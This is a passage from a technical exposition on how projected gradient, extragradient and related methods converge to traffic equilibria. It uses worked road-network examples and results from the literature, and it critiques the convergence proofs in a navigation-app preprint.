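Let p be the current shares, C(p) their path costs, and z the shares after one projected step. If the path costs have Lipschitz constant L, the potential cannot rise far above its tangent:

Φ(z) ≤ Φ(p) + C(p)·(z − p) + (L/2)‖z − p‖²

The obtuse-angle inequality, with p as the other feasible point, gives C(p)·(z − p) ≤ −‖z − p‖²/α. Together,

Φ(z) ≤ Φ(p) − (1/α − L/2)‖z − p‖²

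The bracket is positive when α is below 2/L, so every step that moves the shares lowers the potential Φ. Since Φ has a minimum, the squared step lengths have a finite sum and the steps shrink to zero. Any accumulation point of the iterates is therefore a fixed point, and hence an equilibrium.

Convexity adds a rate. For α up to 1/L and any equilibrium p*, the same two inequalities and the convexity of Φ give

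Φ(z) − Φ(p*) ≤ (‖p − p*‖² − ‖z − p*‖²)/(2α)

Adding this up over T steps cancels all the intermediate distances. The potential never rises, so its last value is no higher than the average, and

Φ(p_T) − Φ(p*) ≤ ‖p_0 − p*‖²/(2αT)

This 1/T rate assumes that the program uses the exact current costs, that L is finite on the whole feasible set, and that the step size stays fixed.

The bound can be very loose. On the two roads with α = 0.5 and everyone starting on B, it guarantees a potential within 0.225 of the minimum after five steps, but the actual difference is less than a millionth.

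The guarantees are weaker when cost measurements are noisy. Krichene and Bayen, in *Robust Convergence of Distributed Routing with Heterogeneous Population Dynamics*, study a family of updates that includes both projected and multiplicative steps. If the step size at step t is proportional to t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the expected potential approaches its minimum at a rate of order log t / t^min(a, 1−a). The rate is fastest at a = 1/2, where it is of order log t / √t.

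Populations may use different exponents, but then the smallest and largest determine the rate. In one of the paper's simulations the exponents are 0.1 and 0.5, for which the formula guarantees only t^(−0.1). Halving that bound takes about a thousand times as many steps.

### Many path patterns, one set of road flows

The error on the two roads shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is called linear convergence. The textbook proof requires a strongly convex potential, one that curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. But the Beckmann potential, as a function of path shares, is usually flat in some directions, even if every road's cost strictly increases with its traffic.

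The two-stage trip from the first section shows this when each stage is a copy of the two-road example. Moving equal shares of traffic from paths AB and BA to AA and BB doesn't change the flow on any road. At equilibrium, three quarters of the traffic takes A in each stage, but the share on AA can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4.

Real networks have this problem on a much larger scale. Li and colleagues cite a case in which one origin-destination pair has more than half a billion paths that some equilibrium uses. In a Chicago network, some pairs have up to 2,000 such paths, although most have only one or two. This matters to planners who need to know where the traffic on a particular road comes from, because an arbitrarily chosen path pattern may change greatly after a small change in the input data.

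Bertsekas and Gafni found a way around the flat directions in 1982. As Magnanti and Perakis summarise the result, strong monotonicity of the road costs is enough for a projection method to work on path flows. The linear rate follows from the shape of the set of equilibria. If x* is the equilibrium road flow, this set contains every feasible p with Δp = x*, so linear equations and inequalities define it. For such sets, Hoffman's error bound says that there is a constant κ with

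distance from p to the nearest equilibrium ≤ κ‖Δp − x*‖

Now let p* be the equilibrium nearest to p, and suppose that the road costs c are strongly monotone with constant μ, which for separate roads means that every slope is at least μ. Then, with x = Δp,

(C(p) − C(p*))·(p − p*) = (c(x) − c(x*))·(x − x*) ≥ μ‖x − x*‖² ≥ (μ/κ²)‖p − p*‖²

In the direction of the nearest equilibrium, the path costs behave as if they were strongly monotone. Since p* is a fixed point and projection never moves two points further apart,

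‖z − p*‖² ≤ ‖p − p* − α(C(p) − C(p*))‖²

Expanding the square leaves a term in ‖C(p) − C(p*)‖². For the gradient of a convex function, this squared norm is at most L(C(p) − C(p*))·(p − p*), so each step multiplies the squared distance to the set of equilibria by at most 1 − α(2 − αL)μ/κ². The flat directions don't prevent convergence because moving along them doesn't lead away from equilibrium.

In the two-stage example, a run that starts with a quarter of the traffic on each path and uses α = 0.2 closes 60% of the remaining distance at every step. It converges to shares of 1/2 on AA, 0 on BB, and 1/4 each on AB and BA.

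Linear convergence can fail when the slope of a road's cost vanishes at the equilibrium, as it does on an empty BPR road. Suppose road A costs 1 + 0.15x⁴, where x is the share of travellers on it, and road B always costs 1, so that A is empty at equilibrium. With α = 1, each step lowers x by only 0.075x⁴, and x takes more than four million steps to fall from 1 to 0.01. This matters little to travellers, because those still on A by then lose less than two billionths of the free-flow travel time. But a program that needs accurate path shares may stop before they are accurate.

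### When one road's delay depends on another's flow

Oncoming traffic slows cars that want to overtake, and drivers who must give way at a junction wait longer when the other road is busy. If two roads affect each other equally, a potential still exists. The effects are usually unequal, and then no potential exists, but the variational inequality still describes the equilibria.

Whether fixed steps converge now depends on how the cost field F changes between two feasible points x and y:

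| Property | (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is at least | Projected steps with fixed α |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0 | can move away from equilibrium |
| Co-coercive | a‖F(x) − F(y)‖², for some a > 0 | converge for α < 2a |
| Strongly monotone, with Lipschitz constant L | μ‖x − y‖², for some μ > 0 | converge linearly for α < 2μ/L² |

Every co-coercive field is monotone, and a strongly monotone field with a finite L is co-coercive with a = μ/L². If the gradient of a convex potential has Lipschitz constant L, it is co-coercive with a = 1/L. This includes the separable case above, where the step-size limit is again 2/L.

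Co-coercivity requires costs to change little when the movement of traffic does little to oppose the change. Expanding the squared distance between two points after a step shows why this is enough:

‖x − y − α(F(x) − F(y))‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖² − α(2a − α)‖F(x) − F(y)‖²

If y is an equilibrium, the run's distance to y never increases, and the costs approach the equilibrium costs. Magnanti and Perakis, who call the property f-monotonicity, use this inequality to prove that every accumulation point of the run is an equilibrium. The run can't have two accumulation points, because once it comes close to one equilibrium it can't move away. It therefore converges to a single equilibrium path pattern, even when there are infinitely many.

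When road costs are co-coercive, path costs are too. Magnanti and Perakis show that the constant a shrinks by at most a factor of nN on a network with n roads and N paths. The square of the largest factor by which the path-road matrix Δ stretches a vector gives a sharper bound. In the two-stage example, it is 4, whereas nN is 16. Path costs need not be strongly monotone even when road costs are, because different path patterns can have identical costs.

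Constant costs are also co-coercive, so the theory allows for roads that never become congested. In an example from Magnanti and Perakis, 20 units of traffic choose among three roads with flows f₁, f₂ and f₃ and costs of

- road 1: f₁ + f₂ + 10
- road 2: f₁/2 + 2f₂ + 5
- road 3: 15

Traffic on road 2 slows down road 1 twice as much as traffic on road 1 slows down road 2, so there is no potential. The field is still co-coercive, with a = 1/5, which guarantees convergence for α below 0.4. At equilibrium, roads 2 and 3 carry 5 and 15 units, and all three roads have a travel time of 15. If everyone starts on road 3 and α is 0.3, road 1 stays empty and the flow on road 2 goes from 0 to 1.5, 2.55 and 3.29. Each step closes 30% of the remaining gap to 5.

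In *On the convergence of projection methods*, Marcotte and Wu (1995) also prove convergence for co-coercive fields. When costs are affine and monotone, they prove linear convergence for methods that use a suitable asymmetric matrix in the projection.

### A monotone field that defeats fixed steps

Plain monotonicity isn't enough, as two groups of travellers who have to give way to each other show. The first group chooses between roads A₁ and B₁, the second between A₂ and B₂. Drivers on A₁ must give way to traffic from A₂, and drivers on A₂ must give way to traffic from B₁. If x is the first group's share on A₁ and y the second group's share on A₂, let the costs be

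- A₁: 1 + y, and B₁: 1.5
- A₂: 1 + (1 − x), and B₂: 1.5

The only equilibrium is x = y = 1/2. When shares change by (dx, dy), the sum in the definition of monotonicity is dy·dx − dx·dy = 0, so the field is monotone but only just. A projected step gives

- new x = x − (α/2)(y − 1/2)
- new y = y + (α/2)(x − 1/2)

The correction is always perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it moves the shares around the equilibrium and slightly outward. Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + α²/4) until the projection takes effect, so a smaller α slows the outward spiral but does not stop it. With α = 0.2, a run that starts at (0.6, 0.5) reaches the edge of the feasible square after about 330 steps.

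The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in the 1970s, avoids the spiral by evaluating the costs twice. It first takes an ordinary projected step to a trial point p̄, then goes back to p and takes the step again with the costs at p̄:

- p̄ = proj[p − αF(p)]
- new p = proj[p − αF(p̄)]

In the example, the trial point lies further around the circle. The method computes the correction at the trial point but applies it at the original point, where it points partly inward. Each step therefore now multiplies the distance by √(1 − α²/4 + α⁴/16), which is below 1 for α below 2. With α = 1, reducing the distance by a factor of 100 takes 45 steps and requires 90 evaluations of the field.

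For any monotone field with Lipschitz constant L and any α below 1/L, the standard guarantee is

‖new p − p*‖² ≤ ‖p − p*‖² − (1 − α²L²)‖p − p̄‖²

Each step therefore reduces the distance to every equilibrium unless the trial point equals p, in which case p is already an equilibrium. The proof uses monotonicity only to show that F(p̄)·(p̄ − p*) is non-negative. A weaker condition, pseudomonotonicity, is enough for this. It requires that F(x)·(x − y) ≥ 0 whenever F(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0.

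### Tests on five road networks

Panicucci and colleagues applied the extragradient method to path flows on five networks. They made the BPR delay on each road depend on that road's flow plus half the flow in the opposite direction. Their program does not need the value of L, because it shortens the step α until α is at most 0.8 times the ratio of the change in flows to the change in costs between p and p̄.

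In Khobotov's earlier version of this rule, the step can shrink but never grow, so one difficult region can slow the rest of the run. Panicucci and colleagues reset α after every iteration to the latest value of the local limit. The running times below are for Matlab on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4.

| Network | Junctions | Origin-destination pairs | Iterations | Time with reset | Time without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
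| Sioux Falls | 24 | 528 | 72 | 1.3 s | 53 s |
| Arezzo | 213 | 2,423 | 42 | 7.1 s | 925 s |
| Lazio | 306 | 5,683 | 64 | 26 s | 2,287 s |
| Barcelona | 1,020 | 7,922 | 120 | 130 s | 4,600 s |
| Winnipeg | 1,052 | 4,345 | 72 | 74 s | 1,137 s |

The reset made the program between 15 and 130 times faster. The starting point also affected the running time. Barcelona took 130 seconds when the program started by loading one origin at a time and updating the costs in between, and 992 seconds when it started by sending everyone down the paths that are shortest on an empty network.

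No pair needed more than three paths, which kept the projections tiny. The stopping rule may partly explain why so few paths were enough. The program stopped when, for every pair, at most a millionth of the demand was on paths that exceeded the shortest travel time by more than a set tolerance. Panicucci and colleagues give 1% as an example tolerance, which allows much larger differences in travel time than the relative gaps of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ that planners usually aim for.

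Stopping when road flows changed by less than 1% on average between iterations produced flows that differed from the more accurate ones by 10% to 24% on average. On one Winnipeg road, they differed by a factor of almost 50.

Their theorem requires pseudomonotone costs, which they don't verify for their cost formula. For a two-way street with equal capacities and free-flow times in both directions, a short calculation fills the gap. Let s and s′ be the slopes of the two directions' delays with respect to their combined loads. The street's costs are monotone if

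(s + s′)² ≤ 16ss′

which holds as long as neither slope is more than 13.9 times the other. One direction's combined load is at most twice the other's, and with the usual exponent of 4 the slope grows with the cube of the load, so the ratio never exceeds 8.

These costs are even co-coercive, because the ratio stays strictly within its limit and the slopes are bounded. Ordinary projected steps with a small enough α would therefore converge on such a network too, without the second projection, so the adaptive step is probably the more valuable part of the method there. With unequal capacities, the ratio can exceed 13.9, and the calculation no longer guarantees monotonicity.

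### Cars, trucks and shared limits

Costs can also be asymmetric because vehicles differ. Bakaryan, Aoun and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hessian–Riemannian flow for multi-population wardrop equilibrium*, compute equilibria for several classes of vehicle. In one test, the cost of using a road with j₁ cars and j₂ trucks is j₁ + j₂ for a car and 0.5j₁ + 1.5j₂ for a truck. An extra truck therefore adds 1 to the cost for each car, while an extra car adds 0.5 to the cost for each truck.

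Here doubling the trucks' costs gives a potential, because it makes both cross-effects equal to 1. It leaves the equilibrium unchanged, since truck drivers compare their costs only with other truck costs. Bakaryan and colleagues use the resulting weighted potential to compute a benchmark solution. For more complicated costs, there may be no such rescaling, and their general proof assumes strict monotonicity instead.

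Their own method follows a continuous path through the interior of the feasible set, so it needs no projection onto the boundary. In the car and truck test, it took 0.09 seconds, versus 7.6 seconds for 500 projected gradient steps, and ended closer to the benchmark. In a test with emission costs, it took 6.9 seconds, versus 150 seconds for projected gradient.

These results are weak evidence about projected steps on path shares, because Bakaryan and colleagues work with road flows. Their projection has to restore the balance of traffic at every junction, and each projected iteration in the car and truck test took about 15 milliseconds, roughly a hundred times as long as a step of their own method. The network has only 15 roads, with 22 possible paths for cars and 14 for trucks, so a path-based program could project by sorting two short lists.

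A limit that all users share is harder to handle because the feasible set is no longer a product of simplices. In *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a shared limit with uncertain coefficients, such as a cap on total emissions when each vehicle's emissions are known only to within a range. The plan must respect the limit in the worst case. They use linear programming duality to replace the infinitely many possible coefficients with a finite set of extra variables and constraints.

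Their algorithm attaches prices to the constraints and adjusts these prices along with the users' choices. Users can still project separately, and the price of the shared limit discourages them from exceeding it. The convergence proof assumes that individual costs are strongly convex and that the common congestion price is strongly monotone. They simulate electric car charging rather than road traffic.

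### The continuous-time version

As the step size tends to zero, the projected steps trace out a continuous path. Nagurney and Zhang (1997), in *Projected dynamical systems in the formulation, stability analysis, and computation*, interpret this path as travellers gradually changing routes. They define the velocity of the path shares as

dp/dt = limit of (proj[p − δC(p)] − p)/δ as δ falls to 0

On every path that carries traffic, this gives dp_s/dt = λ − C_s, where λ is the same kind of reference cost as in the projection formula. The process is stationary exactly at the user equilibria. Nagurney and Zhang compute it with Euler's method, which replaces the continuous motion with short straight steps. Each of these is again a projected gradient step.

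With a potential, dΦ/dt = −‖dp/dt‖², so Φ keeps falling until the process reaches equilibrium. This process is continuous and has no steps that could overshoot, so it needs no step-size limit. Without a potential, monotone costs still guarantee that the distance to an equilibrium never increases, but it may never decrease either. In the give-way example, the continuous process circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. The discrete method spirals outward only because its steps have finite length, so stability in continuous time doesn't guarantee that a program converges.

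The process is odd as a model of daily travel because two paths with the same cost lose traffic at the same rate, even if one carries 50% of the travellers and the other 1%. If people decided independently whether to switch, the busier path would lose far more of them. This does happen in a model that Michael Smith proposed in 1984, because the flow from one path to another is proportional to both the cost difference and the traffic on the costlier path.

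At equilibrium all used paths have the same cost, so no traveller has a reason to prefer one, yet the costs stay equal only if travellers keep to the unequal equilibrium shares. To explain why they would, Li, Wang and Nie (2023) suggest in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* that travellers remember the total of all past costs on each path and choose paths with lower totals more often. The totals still differ after the current costs become equal, and this keeps the shares unequal. With a constant learning rate, this rule is the multiplicative update from the previous sections. They prove that the rule converges from any finite initial preferences if the learning rate is small enough or shrinks slowly enough.

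### Which equilibrium the process reaches

When many path patterns are in equilibrium, planners often select the one with the highest entropy. If all travellers are interchangeable, more assignments of travellers to paths produce this pattern than any other, so it is the most likely one when planners know only the equilibrium road flows.

In the most likely equilibrium of the two-stage example, the two choices are independent. Three quarters of travellers take A in the first stage, and three quarters of each resulting group take A in the second, which gives shares of 9/16 on AA, 1/16 on BB, and 3/16 on each of AB and BA. Li and colleagues cite taxi data in which drivers roughly follow this rule of equal proportions.

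They prove that the multiplicative update reaches the most likely equilibrium if it starts with equal shares on all paths. A change of path shares that leaves every road flow the same also has a total cost of zero, so in the two-stage example the update keeps the ratio (p_AA·p_BB)/(p_AB·p_BA) at its initial value. With equal starting shares this ratio is 1, and the most likely equilibrium is the only equilibrium with that value. From other starts, the update reaches the equilibrium whose path shares differ least from the initial shares, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learning rate doesn't affect which equilibrium this is.

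As long as no share reaches zero, projected steps preserve the sum p_AA + p_BB − p_AB − p_BA rather than a ratio. A run that starts from equal shares therefore ends with 1/2 on AA, 1/4 each on AB and BA, and none on BB, although everyone who takes B in the first stage would do equally well taking it in the second.

Li and colleagues conjecture that projected steps always end at the equilibrium nearest to the start in Euclidean distance. This is true if the projection never cuts off a share, because the run then moves only at right angles to the flat directions, but it can fail otherwise.

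For a counterexample, let each first-stage road have a cost of ten times its flow. In the second stage, let the upper road's cost equal its flow and the lower road's cost equal its flow plus 0.2. All road costs strictly increase with flow, as the conjecture assumes. Let everyone start on the upper road in both stages, with α = 0.05, well below 2/L.

| Path | Start | Nearest equilibrium | End of the run |
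|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, upper | 1 | 0.5 | 0.446 |
| Lower, lower | 0 | 0.4 | 0.346 |
| Upper, lower | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |
| Lower, upper | 0 | 0.1 | 0.154 |

In the first three steps, the projection keeps the upper-lower path's share of traffic at zero because the path's cost is too high. By the fourth step, congestion on the first upper road has eased enough for the path to gain traffic. Its final share depends on the step size and tends to 4.9% as α goes to zero, so taking smaller steps does not make the conjecture true.

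A program that must report path shares can avoid this dependence by first computing the equilibrium road flows and then choosing one of the path patterns that produce them, for example by maximising entropy.

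## Convergence when each user splits a fixed demand over paths

When users divide a demand over paths, the joint field F lists each user's own marginal cost on each road. If user i has load x_{i,e} on road e and the total load is X_e, the entry is

F_{i,e} = c_e(X_e) + x_{i,e}c_e′(X_e)

Unlike path costs, these entries usually have no common potential, so the convergence proof for negligible travellers applies only in special cases. The most important case is when road costs increase linearly with flow.

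### Straight-line costs

Suppose all users face the same road costs, c_e(X) = a_eX + b_e. Then every user's own marginal costs are derivatives of the single function

Ψ = Σ_e [ b_eX_e + (a_e/2)(X_e² + Σ_i x_{i,e}²) ]

The function's derivative with respect to x_{i,e} is b_e + a_eX_e + a_ex_{i,e}, which equals F_{i,e}. The function is the Beckmann potential plus a term that grows when a few users supply most of a road's traffic. It is strictly convex in the users' road loads, so the equilibrium loads are unique. Harks traces this potential to work by Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses in 2009. The potential requires all users to have the same cost functions. If each user has their own slopes, Klimm and Warode showed that computing an equilibrium on a general network is PPAD-hard, which suggests that no fast general method exists.

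The potential decreases at every simultaneous step if α is below 2/L. L depends on how quickly the users' own marginal costs change with their loads. On a road with slope a, when one user adds a small load, that user's marginal cost rises at the rate 2a and every other user's rises at the rate a. The matrix of these rates is a(I + 11ᵀ), where 1 is the vector of ones. If some users add load and others remove the same total amount, the marginal costs change at the rate a. If all n users add the same amount, they change at the rate (n + 1)a. So L is (n + 1) times the steepest slope if the program updates loads on parallel roads.

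Suppose n users each split a demand of 1/n between the two roads of the running example. As long as the projection doesn't clip any loads, each simultaneous step multiplies the error in road A's total load by 1 − 1.5(n + 1)α and any difference between two users' loads by 1 − 1.5α.

| Users | L | Guaranteed limit, 2/L | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
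| 10 | 22 | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| 100 | 202 | 0.0099 | 0.0132 |

These limits apply to programs that update loads. If a program updates shares with the same own marginal costs, a user with demand 1/n moves only 1/n as much traffic for a given α. The exact limit becomes 4n/(3(n + 1)), which rises from 2/3 towards 4/3, the limit for negligible travellers. Dividing a fixed demand among more users therefore does not by itself require smaller steps in the shares. In a navigation app, however, each new user adds a vehicle, so total demand grows with n. Shares and loads are the same numbers in this case, and the safe step shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + 1).

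The small step also slows down one part of the adjustment. Suppose there are two users, α is 0.2, and the run starts with user 1 entirely on A and user 2 entirely on B:

| Step | User 1's load on A | User 2's load on A | Total on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.125 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.183 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.391 | 0.220 | 0.611 |
| Equilibrium | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.611 |

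The total flow on road A is almost exactly right after two steps, but the difference between the users shrinks by only 30% per step. With 100 users and the step size that corrects the total in one step, differences between users shrink by 1% per step and take about 70 steps to halve. A program that stops when the road flows settle can therefore return splits for individual users that are still far from equilibrium.

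### Curved costs and the number of users

Without a potential, the next property to check is monotonicity. Harks determines which road costs make the joint field monotone in every game with n users. Each cost must be nondecreasing, x·c(x) must be convex, and the curvature must satisfy

x c″(x) ≤ γ_n c′(x), where γ_n = 2(n + 1)/(n − 1)

for every load x. If a cost breaks this inequality at some load, there is a game with n users in which the field is not monotone. Particular games may still be monotone, because other roads can compensate.

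The inequality comes from one extreme case. User 1 supplies the whole load s on a road and withdraws a small amount ε, while each of the other n − 1 users adds 2ε/(n − 1), so the total rises by ε. The two effects of the slope c′ on user 1's marginal cost cancel, leaving an increase of sc″ε even though user 1 has reduced their load. This contributes −sc″ε² to the sum that must be non-negative. The other users' marginal costs rise along with their loads, which contributes γ_nc′ε² in total. The field is monotone in this direction only if γ_nc′ ≥ sc″, and Harks proves that no other direction is worse.

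For a cost of the form b + ax^m, the ratio xc″/c′ is m − 1, so the largest safe power is

m = 1 + 2(n + 1)/(n − 1) = (3n + 1)/(n − 1)

| Users | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe power | 7 | 5 | 4.33 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.44 | 3 |

BPR costs with the usual exponent of 4 meet the condition for up to five users. The argument treats each road separately, so n only needs to count the users who can use a given road. Twenty companies in a city therefore meet the condition if each road is open to at most five of them.

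Traffic from outside the game helps. If a fixed background flow τ uses a road, the users' cost is a power of x + τ, and Harks gives the ratio as (m − 1)x/(x + τ). With m = 4, this is at most 2 if x is at most 2τ. Quartic costs are safe for any number of users if background traffic always makes up at least a third of the flow on every road. For ten users, about 19% is enough. In the model of Yang and colleagues, drivers who do not use the app are such a background flow.

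The extreme situation also shows why the condition is strict for large populations, even though a large population of small users resembles negligible travellers, whose field is monotone for any increasing road costs. It requires one user to supply all the traffic on a road. Suppose instead that no user supplies more than a fraction θ of it. Then Σ_i x_{i,e}² is at most θX_e², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that

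X c″(X) ≤ 2c′(X)/√θ

is enough for monotonicity among such traffic patterns, however many users there are. For quartic costs this allows any θ up to 4/9. It is only a local guarantee, because a run may pass through patterns in which one user is almost alone on a road.

### Several equilibria, and one that repels

The curvature condition also determines when the costs alone guarantee a unique equilibrium. Harks considers classes of costs that stay in the class after rescaling and after adding a constant. For such a class, every game with n users has exactly one Nash equilibrium if and only if all the costs satisfy the curvature condition and the marginal cost c(x) + xc′(x) is strictly increasing. This equivalence also holds for directed road networks. A power of 4 is too high to satisfy the curvature condition with six users, so some networks with BPR costs, at the usual parameters of 0.15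 and 4, have more than one equilibrium for six users.

The proof counts fixed points of a projected gradient step with α = 1. In the earlier plot of a single share before and after a step, the curve starts at or above the diagonal and ends at or below it. If it crosses from below to above at some equilibrium, it must also cross in the other direction on both sides of that point. The Brouwer degree, a topological count, extends this argument to higher dimensions. An equilibrium can't be the only one if the field's derivative matrix, restricted to feasible directions, has a negative determinant there.

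Harks gives a numerical example with three users and cost functions of degree six, the lowest degree at which a polynomial with non-negative coefficients can violate the condition for three users. In that example the users follow slightly modified dynamics and can move only a little. A small change turns it into a game for ordinary projected steps. In the new game, three narrow roads connect three towns in a triangle. The delay on each road is 119/150 + x⁶/6, where x is the total traffic in both directions. Each user ships 0.99 units between a different pair of towns, either by the direct road or by a detour over the other two. If each user sends y units by the detour, every road carries 0.99 + y.

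| Detour y | Own marginal cost, direct | Own marginal cost, detour | Equilibrium? | Each user's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.892 | 1.900 | yes | 0.941 |
| 0.01 | 1.940 | 1.940 | yes | 0.960 |
| 0.05 | 2.148 | 2.130 | no | 1.044 |
| 0.0901 | 2.381 | 2.381 | yes | 1.143 |

When all users send slightly more traffic by the detour, the roads become busier and their cost curves steeper. Each user has far more of their own load on the direct road than on either detour road, so their marginal cost rises faster on the direct road. Up to about y = 0.052, sending more traffic by the detour therefore makes the detour more attractive. Beyond that point its advantage shrinks, disappearing at y = 0.0901.

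Near the middle equilibrium, a projected step on path flows multiplies a deviation in y shared by all users by 1 + 0.4α. This factor exceeds 1 for every positive step size α, so the deviation grows, though more slowly with smaller steps. With α = 0.1, a run that starts with y = 0.011 for all users converges to 0.0901, and one that starts at 0.009 converges to 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, but total costs are 21% higher in the first. Multiple equilibria and instability occur here even though each user's cost is always convex in their own shares.

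### Regularised Frank-Wolfe dynamics

Harks's stability theorems concern a continuous process,

dx/dt = proj[−F(x)/η] − x

Here η is a positive number and proj is the Euclidean projection onto the feasible loads. Each user moves steadily towards a smoothed best response to current own marginal costs. The process has a close connection to projected gradient steps, because with α = 1/η,

proj[−F(x)/η] = proj[x − α(F(x) + ηx)]

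The target is the result of one projected step on the modified field F(x) + ηx. The rest points are fixed points of that step, so for a fixed η they are usually close to Nash equilibria but not equal to them.

For the same kinds of cost class as before, Harks proves that every rest point is locally stable in every n-user game and for every η if and only if the costs satisfy the curvature condition. Under this condition, the process also converges to its unique rest point from any starting point. In the degree-six example with η = 0.03, a small common deviation instead grows at a rate of about 7.9 per unit of time.

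The positive half of this theorem does not by itself prove that projected gradient steps converge. The process approaches its target gradually, but a program that jumped to the target would take a step of length 1/η, often far above the safe limit. The term ηx also makes any monotone field strongly monotone, and ordinary projected steps lack this term. The negative half carries over more directly. If F's derivative matrix has a negative eigenvalue at an equilibrium where every path carries traffic, projected steps move away from it at any step size, as in the triangle.

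On parallel roads, the field may fail to be monotone even when there are only two roads, but Harks proves that every rest point at which all users use all roads is locally stable, without any curvature condition. This holds because the total loads change independently of how the users share them. Changes in the total loads depend on the numbers (n + 1)c_e′ + X_ec_e″, and changes in the differences between users depend on the slopes c_e′. None of these numbers is negative, so the eigenvalues of the derivative matrix are real and non-negative.

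The same calculation applies to projected gradient steps. If all slopes are positive at an equilibrium where every user uses every road, runs that start close enough converge at a linear rate for

α < 2 / max_e[(n + 1)c_e′ + X_ec_e″]

With quartic BPR costs, the bracket is at most (n + 4)c_e′. This equilibrium is also unique if the costs are strictly increasing and convex, by a theorem in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* that covers parallel roads and allows each user to have different costs. The theorems do not establish whether runs from starting points far from it always reach the equilibrium.

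Another method for parallel roads uses no gradient steps. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018), in *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions*, guess each user's marginal cost at equilibrium, compute the demands that would produce those costs, and correct the guesses by nested binary searches. The running time is practical for a few users but grows exponentially with the number of users.

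### Two convergence proofs for navigation apps

Yang and colleagues make a much broader claim in their 2024 preprint. Proposition 2 states that simultaneous projected steps converge to a Nash equilibrium if each user's expected cost is differentiable and is convex in that user's own shares. Proposition 3 states that, under the same assumptions, the steps also converge with probability 1 when each user updates at random times. Because the model evaluates costs at expected flows, its users are mathematically equivalent to users who split a fixed demand over paths. The triangle example shows that the two assumptions are weak, and neither proof establishes its proposition.

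The proof of Proposition 2 follows the distance to an equilibrium P*. A projected step never lengthens a move, so

‖P_{k+1} − P*‖² ≤ ‖P_k − P*‖² − 2α_kF(P_k)·(P_k − P*) + α_k²‖F(P_k)‖²

In the third step of the proof, Yang and colleagues drop the middle term because, they say, the proposition's assumptions imply that F(P)·(P − P*) is never negative. Monotonicity would imply this, but convexity in each user's own shares does not. In the triangle, let P* be the equilibrium with y = 0.01 and P the pattern with y = 0.05. The inner product is 3 × (−0.0178) × 0.04, or about −0.002, so a small step from P leads away from P*.

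The proof then assumes that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the distance to P* can rise only by ever smaller amounts and converges to a limit. The fifth step of the proof concludes that the shares converge to P*, which would require that limit to be zero.

Matching pennies shows that it need not be. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Each player's expected cost is linear in their own probabilities, so it satisfies both assumptions, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. Let u and v be the distances of the players' probabilities of heads from 1/2. If a win is worth 1 and a loss costs 1, a projected step gives

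- new u = u + 2αv
- new v = v − 2αu

The inner product F(P)·(P − P*) is always zero, so the third step of the proof is correct here. But every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + 4α²). With α = 1/(2k) at step k, the squared step sizes have a finite sum, and the product of these factors converges to √(sinh π/π), or 1.92. In a run that starts at u = 0.1 and v = 0, the distance converges to 0.192, but the probabilities do not converge because they keep circling the equilibrium. They complete the first turn after about 400 steps and the second after about 210,000.

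This field is monotone, so assuming monotonicity as well would not make the proposition true. With a constant α the run spirals outward, as in the give-way example. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, note that gradient steps diverge to infinity in games of this type when the players' choices are unconstrained. Matching pennies is not a routing game with increasing road costs, so it refutes the proposition's general reasoning but not every application of it.

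The proof also omits the assumption that the step sizes have an infinite sum, which matters even for straight-line costs. On the two roads, two users start with everything on B, and α starts at 0.1 and halves at every step. The squares of the step sizes sum to 0.013 and the costs have a convex potential, but the load on A stalls at 0.405, a third below the equilibrium load of 0.611, because the remaining steps are too short to cover the distance.

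The proof of Proposition 3 has these gaps and two more. It tracks each user's distance from their equilibrium shares separately, so it requires each user's part of the inner product to be non-negative. This condition fails even in the simplest games. Suppose user 1 has 0.4 on road A and user 2 has nothing there. User 1 has more on A than the equilibrium load of 0.306, but A is so empty that user 1's marginal cost is lower there than on B. The next step therefore increases user 1's load on A and moves user 1 further from equilibrium.

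The second problem is that the proof may divide by zero. The proof defines S_k, which combines the expected distance with a constant multiple of the sum of all remaining squared steps. It shows that S_k never increases, writes this as S_{k+1} ≤ γS_k with γ between 0 and 1, and later divides by 1 − γ. Nothing in the argument excludes γ = 1. Fixing γ below 1 would create another problem, because S_k includes the remaining squared steps, so the step sizes would have to shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence. Their sum would then be finite, and the run could stall as in the two-user example.

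### Convergence under corrected assumptions

With straight-line costs, both propositions are true for a suitable fixed step size. The potential Ψ falls at every simultaneous step if α is below 2/L, and the users' road loads converge linearly if all slopes are positive. The same limit on α is enough when a random subset of users updates at each step. The obtuse-angle inequality holds for each user who updates, so the potential cannot rise. If every user has a positive probability of updating at each step, the expected decrease is at least a fixed fraction of the decrease guaranteed for a simultaneous step, so the run approaches equilibrium with probability 1. These results cover the first of the two networks that Yang and colleagues simulate, where the BPR exponent is 1.

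Curved costs also cause no difficulty if all users have the same endpoints, demand and initial shares. Simultaneous steps then keep the users identical, and each one always has X_e/n on road e. The own marginal cost c_e + (X_e/n)c_e′ is the derivative of

(1/n) X_ec_e(X_e) + (1 − 1/n) ∫₀^{X_e} c_e(u) du

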